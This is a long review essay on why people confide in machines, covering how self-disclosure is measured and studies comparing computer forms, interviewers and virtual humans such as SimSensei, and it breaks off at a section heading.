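# Self-disclosure to machines: why people confide in them and what AI design should do about it

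## What self-disclosure is and how researchers measure it

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information about oneself. The other party is usually a friend, partner, doctor or counsellor, but it can also be a form on a screen, a robot or a chatbot. People now disclose a good deal to machines. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a workshop paper on chatbots and voice assistants, cites an April 2025 Harvard Business Review article that ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI.

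When do people tell a machine things they keep from other people, and is that good for them? There is strong evidence in some settings, and none in others, for the common belief that people are franker with a machine because it cannot think badly of them. Findings differ partly because researchers measure quite different things and call them all self-disclosure.

### Amount, intimacy and honesty

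The amount of a disclosure is how much a person tells, measured in words, minutes or topics. Its intimacy is how private the matter is. Its honesty is whether the account is true and leaves out nothing important. These can vary independently. A man who talks for ten minutes about his commute has disclosed a lot, but none of it is very private. "I hit my son last night" is only six words long but very intimate. A woman who drinks a bottle of wine a night but tells her doctor she drinks two glasses has made a personal disclosure that is false.

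Psychologists who study relationships mostly focus on the amount and intimacy of disclosure. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes people growing closer as they disclose more broadly (over more topics) and more deeply (on more private ones). Breadth is easier to achieve than depth, and chatbot users achieve it. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* followed 28 users over 12 weeks and found that their conversations ranged from emotional troubles to everyday matters.

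Survey researchers care mostly about honesty, so when they report that people "disclose more" to a computer, they usually mean that more people admitted to something. When chatbot researchers report the same, they often mean that people wrote longer or more personal messages, or only that people felt more willing to disclose. A finding of one kind is therefore weak evidence for the other.

*A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots* (2025) defines "subjective self-disclosure" as the degree to which people perceive themselves to be sharing personal information. A transcript will not show this perception, which may differ between speakers who make the same remark about a parent's health.

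### What holds people back

According to Cox, people weigh the risks of disclosure against its benefits and hold back when they expect the risks to be greater. At least four considerations can lead them to stay silent.

Fear of negative evaluation is the worry that the listener will think badly of the speaker. It can keep someone quiet even when the listener would have been kind. Impression management is shaping what one says to look good to the listener, whether out of that fear or out of vanity. When many survey respondents do this, the result is social desirability bias, the tendency to under-report what others disapprove of (drug use, debt) and over-report what they approve of (voting, exercise).

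Someone who feels no shame may still have good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure can have practical consequences. A pilot who tells a doctor about depression may lose the right to fly. An entry in a medical record may outlast the illness, and a frightened family may start to watch the person closely. Perceived burden, finally, is the belief that telling others about one's troubles would weigh on them. A student who doesn't fear her mother's judgment may still say nothing because her mother has enough to deal with.

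It is useful to distinguish these barriers because a machine does not affect them equally. A chatbot cannot be inconvenienced or upset, so confiding in it should largely remove perceived burden. It may also lower the fear of judgment, though perhaps only while the user believes that no person is watching. It does not by itself remove practical consequences, since a company may store the conversation and other people may read it. A study in which people disclose more to a machine therefore cannot show which barriers the machine lowered unless the researchers varied them one at a time.

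### What draws disclosure out

Even when barriers to disclosure are removed, people need a reason to speak. One is rapport, the feeling of being attended to and understood. Human listeners build it with nods, short encouraging sounds and questions that follow from what the speaker just said. Engineers have tried to reproduce these signals in robots and in virtual humans, which are animated on-screen characters that talk with the user.

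People also tend to reciprocate, disclosing more to someone who has disclosed something to them. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* pooled 53 studies that compared counsellors who revealed something about themselves with counsellors who did not. Clients and study participants saw the disclosing counsellors more favourably and rated themselves more likely to disclose to them. These ratings measure stated willingness, so they do not establish that people went on to disclose more. Cox lists several studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that first "disclosed" something itself, which is surprising because a chatbot has no past to disclose.

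Then there is liking. Collins and Miller (1994), in *Self-disclosure and liking*, combined the existing research in a meta-analysis and found support for three separate effects:

- people who disclose intimate things tend to be better liked than people who disclose less;
- people disclose more to those whom they already like;
- people come to like others as a result of having disclosed to them.

The strength of the link varied with the study's design, the type of disclosure and the discloser's gender. Between two people, the three effects can reinforce one another, because each disclosure raises liking on both sides and so encourages more disclosure. The loop is uneven with a machine, but the findings don't imply that a listener has to like the speaker back for the speaker's attachment to grow. A user who has told a chatbot a secret might therefore feel warmer towards it and tell it more.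 This is an extrapolation, because Collins and Miller reviewed research on people.

The cues that build rapport can also make people worry about being judged, because a machine that seems attentive seems more like a person. Cox notes that studies conflict on whether more social presence (the sense that somebody is there) helps or hinders disclosure. If rapport encourages disclosure and fear of judgment discourages it, we should expect roughly such mixed results, with the balance depending on how shameful the topic is.

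### Four kinds of measure

The easiest way to measure self-disclosure is to ask people how willing they are to do it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the researchers had users rate seven statements about their comfort in sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, each on a seven-point scale. The answers were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.89. This means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. It doesn't show how much they actually disclose, because people may be comfortable with confiding but never do it, or confide despite feeling uncomfortable.

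Coding transcripts measures behaviour more directly. The same researchers sorted users' messages into three levels: high disclosure for sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, low disclosure for messages that mention the user without anything sensitive, and none for messages that do not mention the user. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), on couples who talked with the help of a chatbot, uses a finer scheme. It rates the depth of information, thoughts and feelings separately, each on three levels, so a speaker can score high on facts and low on emotion. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) recorded whether people disclosed because a robot asked or without any prompt. This matters when one machine asks more questions than another, because the extra answers may reflect the script rather than greater trust.

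A transcript contains only what the person chose to say. Coders cannot tell whether someone left out an affair or reported half as many drinks as they had, and they will give a fluent lie about feelings the same score as the truth.

Researchers can also study honesty without knowing who is lying, by comparing how many people report a disapproved behaviour under different conditions. They randomly assign people to answer the same questions either to an interviewer or on a computer. If 12 per cent admit to drug use on the computer and 8 per cent to the interviewer, researchers usually conclude that people answered more honestly on the computer, because random assignment should have made the groups alike and few people falsely report drug use.

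The weak point is the assumption that a higher figure is more accurate. Some people boast, and teenagers may exaggerate their drinking or sexual experience to impress others. Careless answering may be a worse problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 respondents have used heroin, that 40 respondents click yes or no at random, and that everyone else answers truthfully. The random clickers will produce about 20 false admissions, so the survey will show a rate near 3 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. If people click more carelessly when no interviewer is present, these random errors will make them seem more candid with a computer. Researchers can guard against this by checking answers against urine tests or official records where these exist, but there are no such checks for thoughts and feelings.

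The remaining option is observer ratings, in which independent raters watch or listen to recordings and judge how openly a person speaks or how much sadness they show. Raters can notice a long pause or a cracking voice, which a word count leaves out. But they can also mistake expressiveness for openness, and if they can tell whether the speaker was talking to a machine, their expectations may influence their scores.

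### Comparing results, and what happens when measures disagree

To compare studies that used different scales, researchers often convert results into an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose that students report an average of 6 drinks last week on a computer and 5 to an interviewer, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Then

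$$d = \frac{6 - 5}{4} = 0.25.$$

If the answers follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the computer group lie above the interviewer group's average, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a standard deviation of 2, the same extra drink would give a *d* of 0.5, so *d* depends on how much people's answers vary as well as on the machine's effect.

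A value of *d* is also only as reliable as the measure used to calculate it. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments at the University of Glasgow in which every participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a voice assistant. The person was an experimenter, who also secretly operated both machines. Participants rated how much they had disclosed to each on ten items scored from 1 to 7, and software counted their words.

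| Experiment | Felt disclosure: robot / person | Words per disclosure: robot / person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (26 people) | 3.30 / 3.76* | 97 / 132 |
| 2 (27 people) | 3.87 / 4.12 | 46 / 89* |
| 3 (61 people) | 3.26 / 3.63* | 86 / 127* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would rarely produce.*

In Experiment 2, people felt they had told the robot about as much as the person, but they said roughly half as many words to it. The published averages and spreads give a *d* of about 0.3 for the difference between robot and person on the questionnaire and about 1.1 for the difference in words, for the same people in the same conversations. Experiment 1 found the opposite pattern, with a significant difference in how much people felt they had disclosed but not in how much they said.

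Laban and colleagues take this as evidence that perceived and actual disclosure differ. They seem right about the size of the gap, but participants disclosed more to the person on both measures every time, and a non-significant difference in a sample of 26 may only mean that the sample was too small. The experiments are less informative about secrets, because the questions were about work, money, hobbies, relationships and health, and a word count doesn't measure whether anyone admitted to something shameful.

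People's impressions of a listener can also change without a clear change in how much they disclose. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants rated a robot's listening differently depending on whether it gave small signals of attention and followed up on what they said. The coded levels of information, thoughts and feelings they disclosed did not differ significantly in the main comparison. A further analysis found slight upward trends for information and feelings, but these are weak evidence because the *p* values (0.049 and 0.046) were just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

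### Displacement and rehearsal

Measuring what people tell a machine, however accurately, does not show whether telling it is good for them. Much of that depends on what happens afterwards between the user and other people, and there are two rival accounts of this. On the displacement account, telling a machine replaces telling a person. The user no longer feels the need to talk, so a friend who could have helped never hears about the problem. On the rehearsal account, telling a machine makes it easier to tell a person later, because the user has already found the words and said them once without harm.

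In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), young adults in the United States described using AI for something like rehearsal. One participant told the AI how the other person usually behaves so that it could help plan the wording and boundaries of a difficult talk. But another found that the AI's agreement sometimes strengthened his conviction before a confrontation, which is poor preparation for hearing the other side.

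Both accounts could be true, for different people or for the same person at different times. Some confidences fit neither account because they don't replace a conversation with another person or lead to one. The user would otherwise have told nobody, and never tells another person later.

Testing the accounts requires measuring how people interact with each other, and the available measures are rough. The two-wave survey in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured human contact with a single question, which asked how much time per day respondents had spent with others in person over the past week and offered six bands from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours. Someone could spend three hours a day among colleagues and confide in none of them, so a fall in contact is not quite displacement as defined here, which could also happen while contact stays steady. Cause and effect are also hard to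 separate, since people may turn to chatbots because they already lack company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses this by randomly assigning people to three weeks of regular conversation with a companion chatbot or to a control task without AI, then comparing how their relationships with other people fared.

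## Computer forms compared with interviewers and paper

Psychiatrists were among the first to have computers ask people personal questions. At the University of Wisconsin in the early 1970s, the psychiatrist John Greist and David Gustafson, a professor of preventive medicine, built a program that questioned patients about suicide and predicted whether each would attempt it. In a first trial, published in 1973, 22 suicidal patients used the program and preferred it to talking with a physician. According to Time's *A computer may know*, hundreds of depressed patients eventually answered its questions, and in 72 cases the researchers compared its predictions with those of therapists who had interviewed the patients face to face.

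The program did better than clinicians at identifying patients who attempted suicide, but this doesn't show that patients told it more. It fed their answers into a mathematical model, so it may have made better use of the same facts. It was also slightly worse than clinicians at identifying patients who made no attempt. Any program that predicts attempts more often will show this pattern, because it catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. The numbers were also tiny. Time reported that the computer correctly identified three patients.

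A larger study by Levine, Ancil and Roberts, *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, has a similar ambiguity. In it, 102 patients who were in hospital after harming themselves answered questions on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. But the patient's personality also affected how the psychiatrist perceived the illness, so the psychiatrist may have heard much the same account as the computer recorded and judged it differently.

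In *Predictive Value of Baseline Electronic Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (eC–SSRS) Assessments*, Greist, Mundt and colleagues (2014) analysed the records of 8,837 patients in 33 clinical studies who had answered a computer version of a standard suicide-risk interview. Patients who reported more severe suicidal thoughts at the start were more likely to report suicidal behaviour later. Patients gave both reports to the same system, and the analysis had no comparison group interviewed by clinicians, so it cannot show whether patients were franker with the computer than they would have been with a clinician. ERT, which pays royalties for the use of the system, funded the work, and several authors had a financial stake in the system.

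Greist and colleagues point out that computers ask every question every time. Some clinicians leave out the question about suicide because they wrongly fear that asking will plant the idea. A computer could therefore collect more disclosures than a clinician, even from patients who would have been equally frank with both.

### Thirty-nine experiments, 1969 to 1994

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 published experiments, with 100 measures in total, on whether people disclose more to a computer. Each experiment compared answers given on a computer with answers given on paper or in a face-to-face interview, either by the same people or by a separate group. The questions ranged from criminal records and psychiatric symptoms to consumer complaints.

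The average effect was a *d* of 0.33 in favour of the computer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), but results varied widely between studies. *Q*, a standard index of this variation, was about 340, whereas it should have been about 38 if all the studies had been estimating the same underlying effect. When Weisband and Kiesler removed the six most discrepant studies, *Q* fell to 49 and the average effect to 0.21.

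Neither average deserves much weight. Six studies accounted for over a third of the original average. Dropping studies because they disagree with the rest is a useful check, but it isn't a reason to believe the average of the remaining studies. Looking at where the effect was large and where it was small is more informative.

| What the researchers compared | Effect (*d*) | *p* value for the difference |
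|---|---|---|
| Computer against interviewer / against paper | 0.62 / 0.20 | below 0.0001 |
| Sensitive / other questions | 0.35 / 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Standardised tests / other measures | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Alone at the computer / others present | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Students / other adults who were not patients | 0.29 / 0.16 | 0.18 |
| All-female / all-male samples | 0.47 / 0.22 | 0.19 |

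The gap in the top row is much the largest. One way to picture it is to draw one person at random from the computer group and one from the comparison group, and ask how likely it is that the computer respondent disclosed more. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between two such people averages *d* standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The probability is therefore

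$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With no effect, *P* is 50 per cent. For the comparison with interviewers (*d* = 0.62) it is about 67 per cent, so the computer respondent would be the more forthcoming in two pairs out of three. For the comparison with paper (*d* = 0.20) it is about 56 per cent, which is not far from a coin toss.

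Only six of the 39 experiments included both an interviewer and a paper form. The two figures therefore come mostly from different studies, and some of the gap between them may reflect differences in who took part and what they were asked.

The result for sensitive questions fits the idea that people hold back from interviewers because they fear being judged. Weisband and Kiesler counted a question as sensitive if casual acquaintances or colleagues would not normally discuss its subject, such as mental health, drug use or a criminal record. Fear of judgment should affect answers about heroin much more than answers about job satisfaction. The effect was also larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults, perhaps because patients have more to lose from what a doctor concludes. But the researchers concede that patients probably also had lower incomes, less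 knowledge of computers and more experience of traditional tests, any of which could have produced the difference.

### Why the effect shrank

The computer's advantage was greatest in the oldest studies. The average *d* was 0.63 for studies from 1969 to 1982, fell to 0.28 for 1983–1986, and rose to 0.44 for 1987–1991. For 1992–1994 it was significantly lower than for 1969–1982 or 1987–1991, though it had not disappeared. Because the decline was uneven, extending it in a straight line would be a poor way to predict results in later decades.

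Weisband and Kiesler had predicted that the effect would decline because they thought people were careless with computers out of ignorance. People would become more guarded as they learned what a computer could do with their answers, or as they stopped being in awe of it. Their own data gave this theory little support. Students knew more about computers than other adults did, so they should have shown a smaller effect, but theirs was if anything larger (0.29 against 0.16), although the difference could be due to chance. Weisband and Kiesler also cite an earlier survey experiment in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge makes people more cautious.

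Another possibility was that the experiments had changed. Early researchers asked more sensitive questions and recruited more patients, and both are associated with larger effects. But this change can't be the whole explanation, because the effect still varied significantly with the year of the study when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive measures or only at patients.

The remaining explanation is the design of the forms. Early programs made people type commands and often did not let them change earlier answers. Someone who typed an embarrassing answer into a 1970s terminal might be stuck with it, when on paper they could have crossed it out. By the 1990s, computer forms had buttons and blanks and looked much like paper ones, which may have reminded people that they were sitting a test. Weisband and Kiesler favoured this explanation but could not test it, because few of the original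 researchers had described their screens in enough detail. That is the main reason it has not been ruled out. If it is right, some of the early "self-disclosure" consisted of answers people would have taken back if they could.

Publication bias might also have contributed. The researchers pooled only published experiments, and a striking result from a new technology is easier to publish than a null one. This would inflate the early figures most, although they did not examine it.

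### The illusion of privacy

Several of the reasons researchers have given for candour on computers are mistakes by the user. People forget they have an audience, feel immune to criticism while absorbed in the task, or have the impression that their answers disappear into the machine. If people disclose for these reasons, Weisband and Kiesler warned, "the world has discovered an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information". Marketers and employers would use it as readily as doctors would.

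In 1996, it was already risky for people to assume that what they typed into a computer was private. Many organisations considered anything on their computers their property and claimed the right to monitor it. American courts could treat an electronic form as documentary evidence. Six assistants at the William Morris talent agency lost their jobs after an administrator mistakenly received candid emails they had exchanged about their bosses. Chatbot users can make the same mistake about privacy.

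Weisband and Kiesler thought that computer forms might need stronger warnings than paper forms do, but they doubted that new wording would be enough. They took the computer scientists' openness as a sign that people get used to risks they know about and stop responding to them. There are other possible explanations, such as that the scientists may have been comfortable with computers, but none gives much reason to think that a warning in small print would have made them more careful.

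### More admissions, but the same scores

Later reviews mostly set the interviewer aside and compared computers with paper alone. Their results look contradictory.

Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants. Everyone filled in an anonymous questionnaire by themselves, on paper or on a computer. The questions were about specific acts and events: drug use, sexual practices, crimes, and experiences such as physical abuse or a suicide attempt. On average, 1.19 times as many people reported such a thing on a computer as on paper (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.11 to 1.28). If 10 people in 100 admit to something on paper, about 12 would admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. Chance could explain the differences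 for delinquency (1.14) and victimisation (1.07).

The ratio also rose with the sensitivity of the question, much as in the older experiments. Gnambs and Kaspar ranked behaviours by sensitivity using a large survey of American teenagers. For each question, they divided the number who skipped it by the number who answered yes. By this measure, heroin and LSD were very sensitive, while marijuana and fighting were hardly sensitive.

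This index gives rare behaviours a high sensitivity score almost automatically, because few people answer yes. Random clicking also inflates the apparent rates of rare behaviours most. If people are a little more careless on computers, the computer's advantage would seem to grow with the sensitivity score even if nobody had become more honest. Sexual abuse, a sensitive topic on this index, showed a much smaller effect than the trend predicted.

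Few researchers have checked such answers against independent evidence, but Gnambs and Kaspar cite three studies in which more admissions went with more accurate ones:

- students under-reported bad grades less in a web survey than on the telephone, judging by university records;
- reports of risky sex predicted actual infections better when people answered a computer with recorded questions than when they answered an interviewer;
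- reports of drug use matched biological tests better on a computer than on paper.

Only the drug study compares a computer with paper. The other two compare a computer with a live interviewer, so they support the value of removing the interviewer but provide little evidence about the effect of answering on a screen. Gnambs and Kaspar also mention work in which anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour but less accurately, perhaps because nobody could hold them accountable for their answers.

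In the American samples, the computer's advantage over paper was larger when people answered alone (an estimated ratio of 1.61) than when others were taking the survey nearby (1.18). Neighbours can often see a screen more easily than a sheet of paper, which would cancel some of the computer's benefit. Neither a supervisor in the room nor a recorded voice reading the questions aloud had a reliable effect on the gap between computer and paper.

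The effect varied over time here too. The model's ratio fell from 1.25 for 1995 to 1.08 for 2000, then rose to 1.19 for 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers lost their novelty in the 1990s and that web surveys then brought a new kind of privacy. The data end in 2010, before most people were answering personal questions on smartphones.

Other reviews found no difference. Dimitra Dodou and Joost de Winter reported in 2014 that social desirability scores were the same on the web as in other surveys that people fill in themselves, according to *Late Responding in Web and Mail Surveys* (Laupper, Kaufmann and Reips, 2023). Three years after their review of sensitive behaviours, Gnambs and Kaspar came to a similar conclusion in *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* (2017). They compared computers and paper on scales of social desirability, personality and psychopathology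 (symptoms of mental disorder), and found an overall effect of 0.01. It made no difference whether anyone supervised the test.

Across many samples, the average difference between web and paper forms in how socially desirable people's answers are is close to zero, but individual experiments vary. In *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, people gave less socially desirable answers on the web than on paper, and even less so when they were anonymous.

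Both sets of results can be right, because they concern different kinds of answer. A social desirability scale typically presents claims that are too good to be true of almost anyone, such as never having been rude or never having envied a friend, rather than asking about secrets. The score is the number of claims the respondent accepts. Someone who accepts them may half believe them, and will go on believing them at a keyboard. There is also no risk in rejecting them, since no one gets into trouble for having once been rude. Admitting to cocaine use might have consequences, so a little extra privacy can make more difference to that answer.

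This explanation fits the psychopathology scales less well, since they do ask about private matters, and many of the sensitive measures in the older experiments were psychiatric tests. But the 2017 review compared average scores. A depression score adds up many mild complaints, such as poor sleep or low energy, that few people bother to hide. If two more people in a hundred admitted to the most shameful symptom, the average would barely change, but a count of those admissions would show the increase.

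The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. A rise from 10 to 12 per cent is a relative increase of 20 per cent, but by a common conversion it corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.1. The choice of format therefore hardly matters to a researcher measuring how anxious a population is, but even a small shift in admissions can noticeably change an estimate of how many people use heroin.

### When a person is at the other end

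In all these studies the computer recorded answers, and nobody replied. The pattern reverses when people use computers to talk to each other. *Reflecting on Connecting* (Ruppel, Gross and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that compared conversation through a computer with face-to-face conversation, and found more self-disclosure face to face. The size of the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether they ran a survey or an experiment, and whether people communicated by text or video.

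In some experiments, people disclose more intimate things over text chat than face to face. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) looked for an explanation in how partners respond to each other's disclosures. In daily life, unlike in such experiments, people choose whom to tell and how. *Offline time is quality time* surveyed 357 people about groups of acquaintances who both met in person and used messaging apps. Respondents reported disclosing more, on more topics and in greater depth, when they met. They communicated more often on the apps, and what they disclosed there was more positive.

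The result from Ruppel and colleagues is compatible with the findings on computer forms, because a person still reads what the user sends through a messaging app. A friend who reads a confession in a text message can still be shocked, remember it and repeat it. The app also removes nods and tone of voice, so the user loses some rapport while still facing most of the risk. If screens themselves made people candid, messaging should have led to more disclosure.

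### The interviewer matters more than the screen

In the old experiments, computers had an advantage of 0.62 over interviewers and 0.20 over paper, which suggests that paper has an advantage of about 0.42 over interviewers. A paper form would therefore provide roughly two-thirds of the computer's advantage over an interviewer. This estimate is crude because the figures come largely from different studies.

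Other estimates also suggest that removing the interviewer increases disclosure more than switching from paper to a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an earlier review by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, in which admissions of illicit drug use rose by a median factor of 1.3 when people filled in the questions themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Switching from paper to a computer raised reports of substance use by a factor of 1.17 in Gnambs and Kaspar's larger review. Tourangeau and Yan found an increase of only 1.08 times for the same switch, across a broader mix of questions.

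These comparisons can't show which feature of an interviewer holds people back, because a form removes the face, the voice, the possible disapproval and the human memory of the answer all at once. Weisband and Kiesler describe two experiments that began to separate these features. In an unpublished one, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people as the interviewer's actual presence did. In the other, by Lee Sproull and colleagues, people answered a computer "counsellor" that was either a talking face or plain text, and they revealed less to the face. Nobody was in the room in either version, so an animated interviewer may bring back some of the reticence that a plain form avoids.

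## The virtual interviewer that people believed was automatic

Replacing an interviewer with a form changes several things at once, and researchers have isolated one of them, the belief that somebody is listening. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes mere presence, another person being in the room, from mere belief, the belief that someone is observing and judging one's answers at that moment, whether or not anyone is. A questionnaire that people fill in alone removes both. In a survey technique that Turner and colleagues described in 1992, the interviewer reads out a question, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. This removes only mere belief. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is still there and they know that somebody will open the envelope later.

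Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies did roughly the opposite, removing the person from the room for all participants and varying only whether they believed the virtual interviewer was automatic.

### One interviewer, described in two ways

The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified ads site. Each participant talked aloud with SimSensei, a virtual woman on a screen. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from. It moved on to symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and ended with cheerful topics, such as what the participant was most proud of. Throughout, the character nodded, asked follow-up questions and expressed sympathy at bad news.

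Before the interview, the experimenter told a randomly chosen group of participants that the character ran on artificial intelligence, which recognised their speech and calculated a reply. The experimenter told the others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and operate the character like a puppet, picking from recorded questions and responses. Both groups were told that they would be alone in the room and that the system preserved their anonymity.

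Who controlled the character did not depend on what the experimenter told the participant. In some sessions, software ran the whole conversation. In others, hidden operators decided when the character should speak, nod or ask for more, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This made four combinations of what the participant was told and who was in control, and in two of them the participant believed something false. The operators were not supposed to know what the participant believed.

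In all four conditions, no other person was in the room, and the interviewer had the same face, voice and stock of questions. Mere presence and rapport should therefore have been about equal whether or not people believed a human was operating the interviewer. If an operator's better timing made people more open, they would have disclosed more when an operator was actually in control, whatever they believed.

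### What the participants reported

After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of negative evaluation, with items adapted to the virtual interviewer. Another had two scales made up of flattering claims about oneself, one for impression management and one for self-deception. The last covered how easy the system was to use.

| Average score | Told computer / told person | Really computer / really person |
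|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 / 18.61* | 17.95 / 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 / 59.76* | 58.38 / 57.68 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 / 68.59 | 66.29 / 69.03 |
| Usability | 72.46 / 68.54 | 67.16 / 73.85* |

*An asterisk marks a difference that Gratch and colleagues report as significant.*

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear and did less to make themselves look good. Whether a computer or a person was actually in control made no detectable difference to either. It did affect usability, probably because the automatic version made more mistakes, but the mistakes don't seem to have made people more guarded.

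The size of the effect on fear needs correcting. The paper prints a *d* of 0.75, which would be close to a large effect, but this doesn't fit its other figures. The test statistic was *F* = 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of people minus the number of groups). For two groups of about equal size,

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{4.90}{130}} \approx 0.39.$$

Calculating from the averages gives the same result. Their standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.4, and the gap of 2.07 points is 0.38 of that. The formula also reproduces the paper's values for usability (0.30 for belief and 0.52 for real control), so the 0.75 is most likely an error. In random pairs like those used earlier for computer forms, the person who believed the interviewer was automatic would be less fearful in about 61 pairs out of 100, compared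 with 70 if *d* were 0.75.

For impression management, the *F* value of 3.88 gives a *d* of about 0.33 and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both effects are plausible, but this evidence alone is not enough to be confident in either.

### People who dropped out of the analysis

Of the 239 people who came to the laboratory, 154 remained after the main exclusions, 77 in each belief group. These 154 still seem to include nine people whose sessions had software failures, since the degrees of freedom in most analyses correspond to 145 people. Another 11 did not complete the fear questionnaire, so the result for fear is based on 134 people, or 56 per cent of the original 239.

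The researchers dropped 21 sessions because the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed. Dropping them is unlikely to have harmed the results much. Most of the other participants lost from the study gave the wrong answer when asked after the interview whether a computer or a human had controlled the character. There must have been about 64 of them.

Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned. Dropping people who did not hold the belief under study makes some sense, but it can bias the result. Suppose many people who heard the puppet story stopped believing it after a clumsy reply, while those always conscious of being watched went on believing it. Dropping the sceptics would leave a larger share of anxious people in the puppet group than in the computer group, and the puppet group would score higher on fear even if the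 story made nobody more afraid. Analysing all participants as originally assigned would have been safer, though it would probably have shown a smaller effect.

### What "a person" meant

The fear questionnaire also favours the computer, because one item is about whether people were afraid of the interviewer noticing their shortcomings. Somebody who thinks the interviewer is a program may say no because programs don't notice shortcomings, even if they felt no freer to talk. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' own reports and no objective measure of disclosure. They argue that response bias can't explain the impression management result, because that scale works indirectly. That seems fair, but the scale measures how people describe themselves on a questionnaire afterwards, not what they told the interviewer.

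The effect of the puppet story is also ambiguous, because the story introduced a person who both asked the questions and watched. Participants' remarks suggest that it was the watching that bothered them. One who had been told about the colleague next door complained of strangers listening in and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Others, who believed the interviewer was a computer, said that a human would have judged them. A third group, told that software was asking the questions while a person silently watched, would have helped to separate the two effects. Without that group, the experiment can't show whether people would be as candid with a machine if they knew somebody was monitoring the conversation.

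### The journal paper

Later in 2014, the same team published a fuller account in *Computers in Human Behavior*, with Gale Lucas as first author. This paper also describes 239 recruits and quotes the same remarks, so it is the same experiment with more measures and does not count as a replication. Even so, people often cite the two papers as if they were interchangeable or reported separate findings.

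The extra measures matter because they do not depend on participants' self-reports. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the researchers analysed video of participants' faces, and an outside observer rated how willing they were to disclose when answering sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) gives harsher examples: what participants felt guilty about, and which event they would like to erase from memory. People who thought only a computer was involved showed more intense sadness, and the observer rated them as more willing to disclose.

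The observer ratings are better evidence than the questionnaires, because believing the interviewer was automatic seems to have changed behaviour that another person could see. Like any observer ratings, though, they aren't evidence of honesty, and someone who looks sadder isn't necessarily giving a fuller account.

Abrams, writing for the university, concluded that patients are more willing to disclose to virtual humans than to actual ones. The experiment did not test this, because everybody talked to the virtual human rather than a doctor. *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* compared an on-screen character with a human interviewer, and the type of interviewer made no difference to the facial expressions, emotions or gaze of people with or without depression. The results don't contradict each other, because this second study varied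 the interviewer while the first varied only how the virtual human was described, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from displayed sadness.

### An earlier test found no effect of belief

Four years earlier, Gratch had worked on a similar experiment with a different outcome. In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) had 83 people answer three questions from an animated character. They told half that the character was a software program and half that it copied the movements of another participant in a different room. The same system actually ran the character for everyone. They also independently varied whether the character nodded as people spoke or just stared at them.

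Believing the interviewer was automatic had no detectable effect on how many of their good qualities people named, how intimate a disappointment they described, or how much they said. The only significant difference was that people who thought they were talking to software felt more scared and ashamed afterwards, which is the opposite of what the theory of mere belief predicts. But the researchers tested about 20 measures, so about one false positive would be expected by chance.

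The study was too small to be strong evidence against the later one. If the true effect were about 0.4, an experiment with 83 people would detect it a little less than half the time. The questions were also milder, and the imagined person was a fellow volunteer, whose opinion people may care about less than that of a member of the research staff.

People did say more to the character that nodded, averaging 226 words compared with 119 to the one that did not (a *d* of about 0.6). But they did not reveal more of their qualities or describe more intimate disappointments. Signs of attention seem to have increased the amount of disclosure without affecting its intimacy.

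### Socially anxious people

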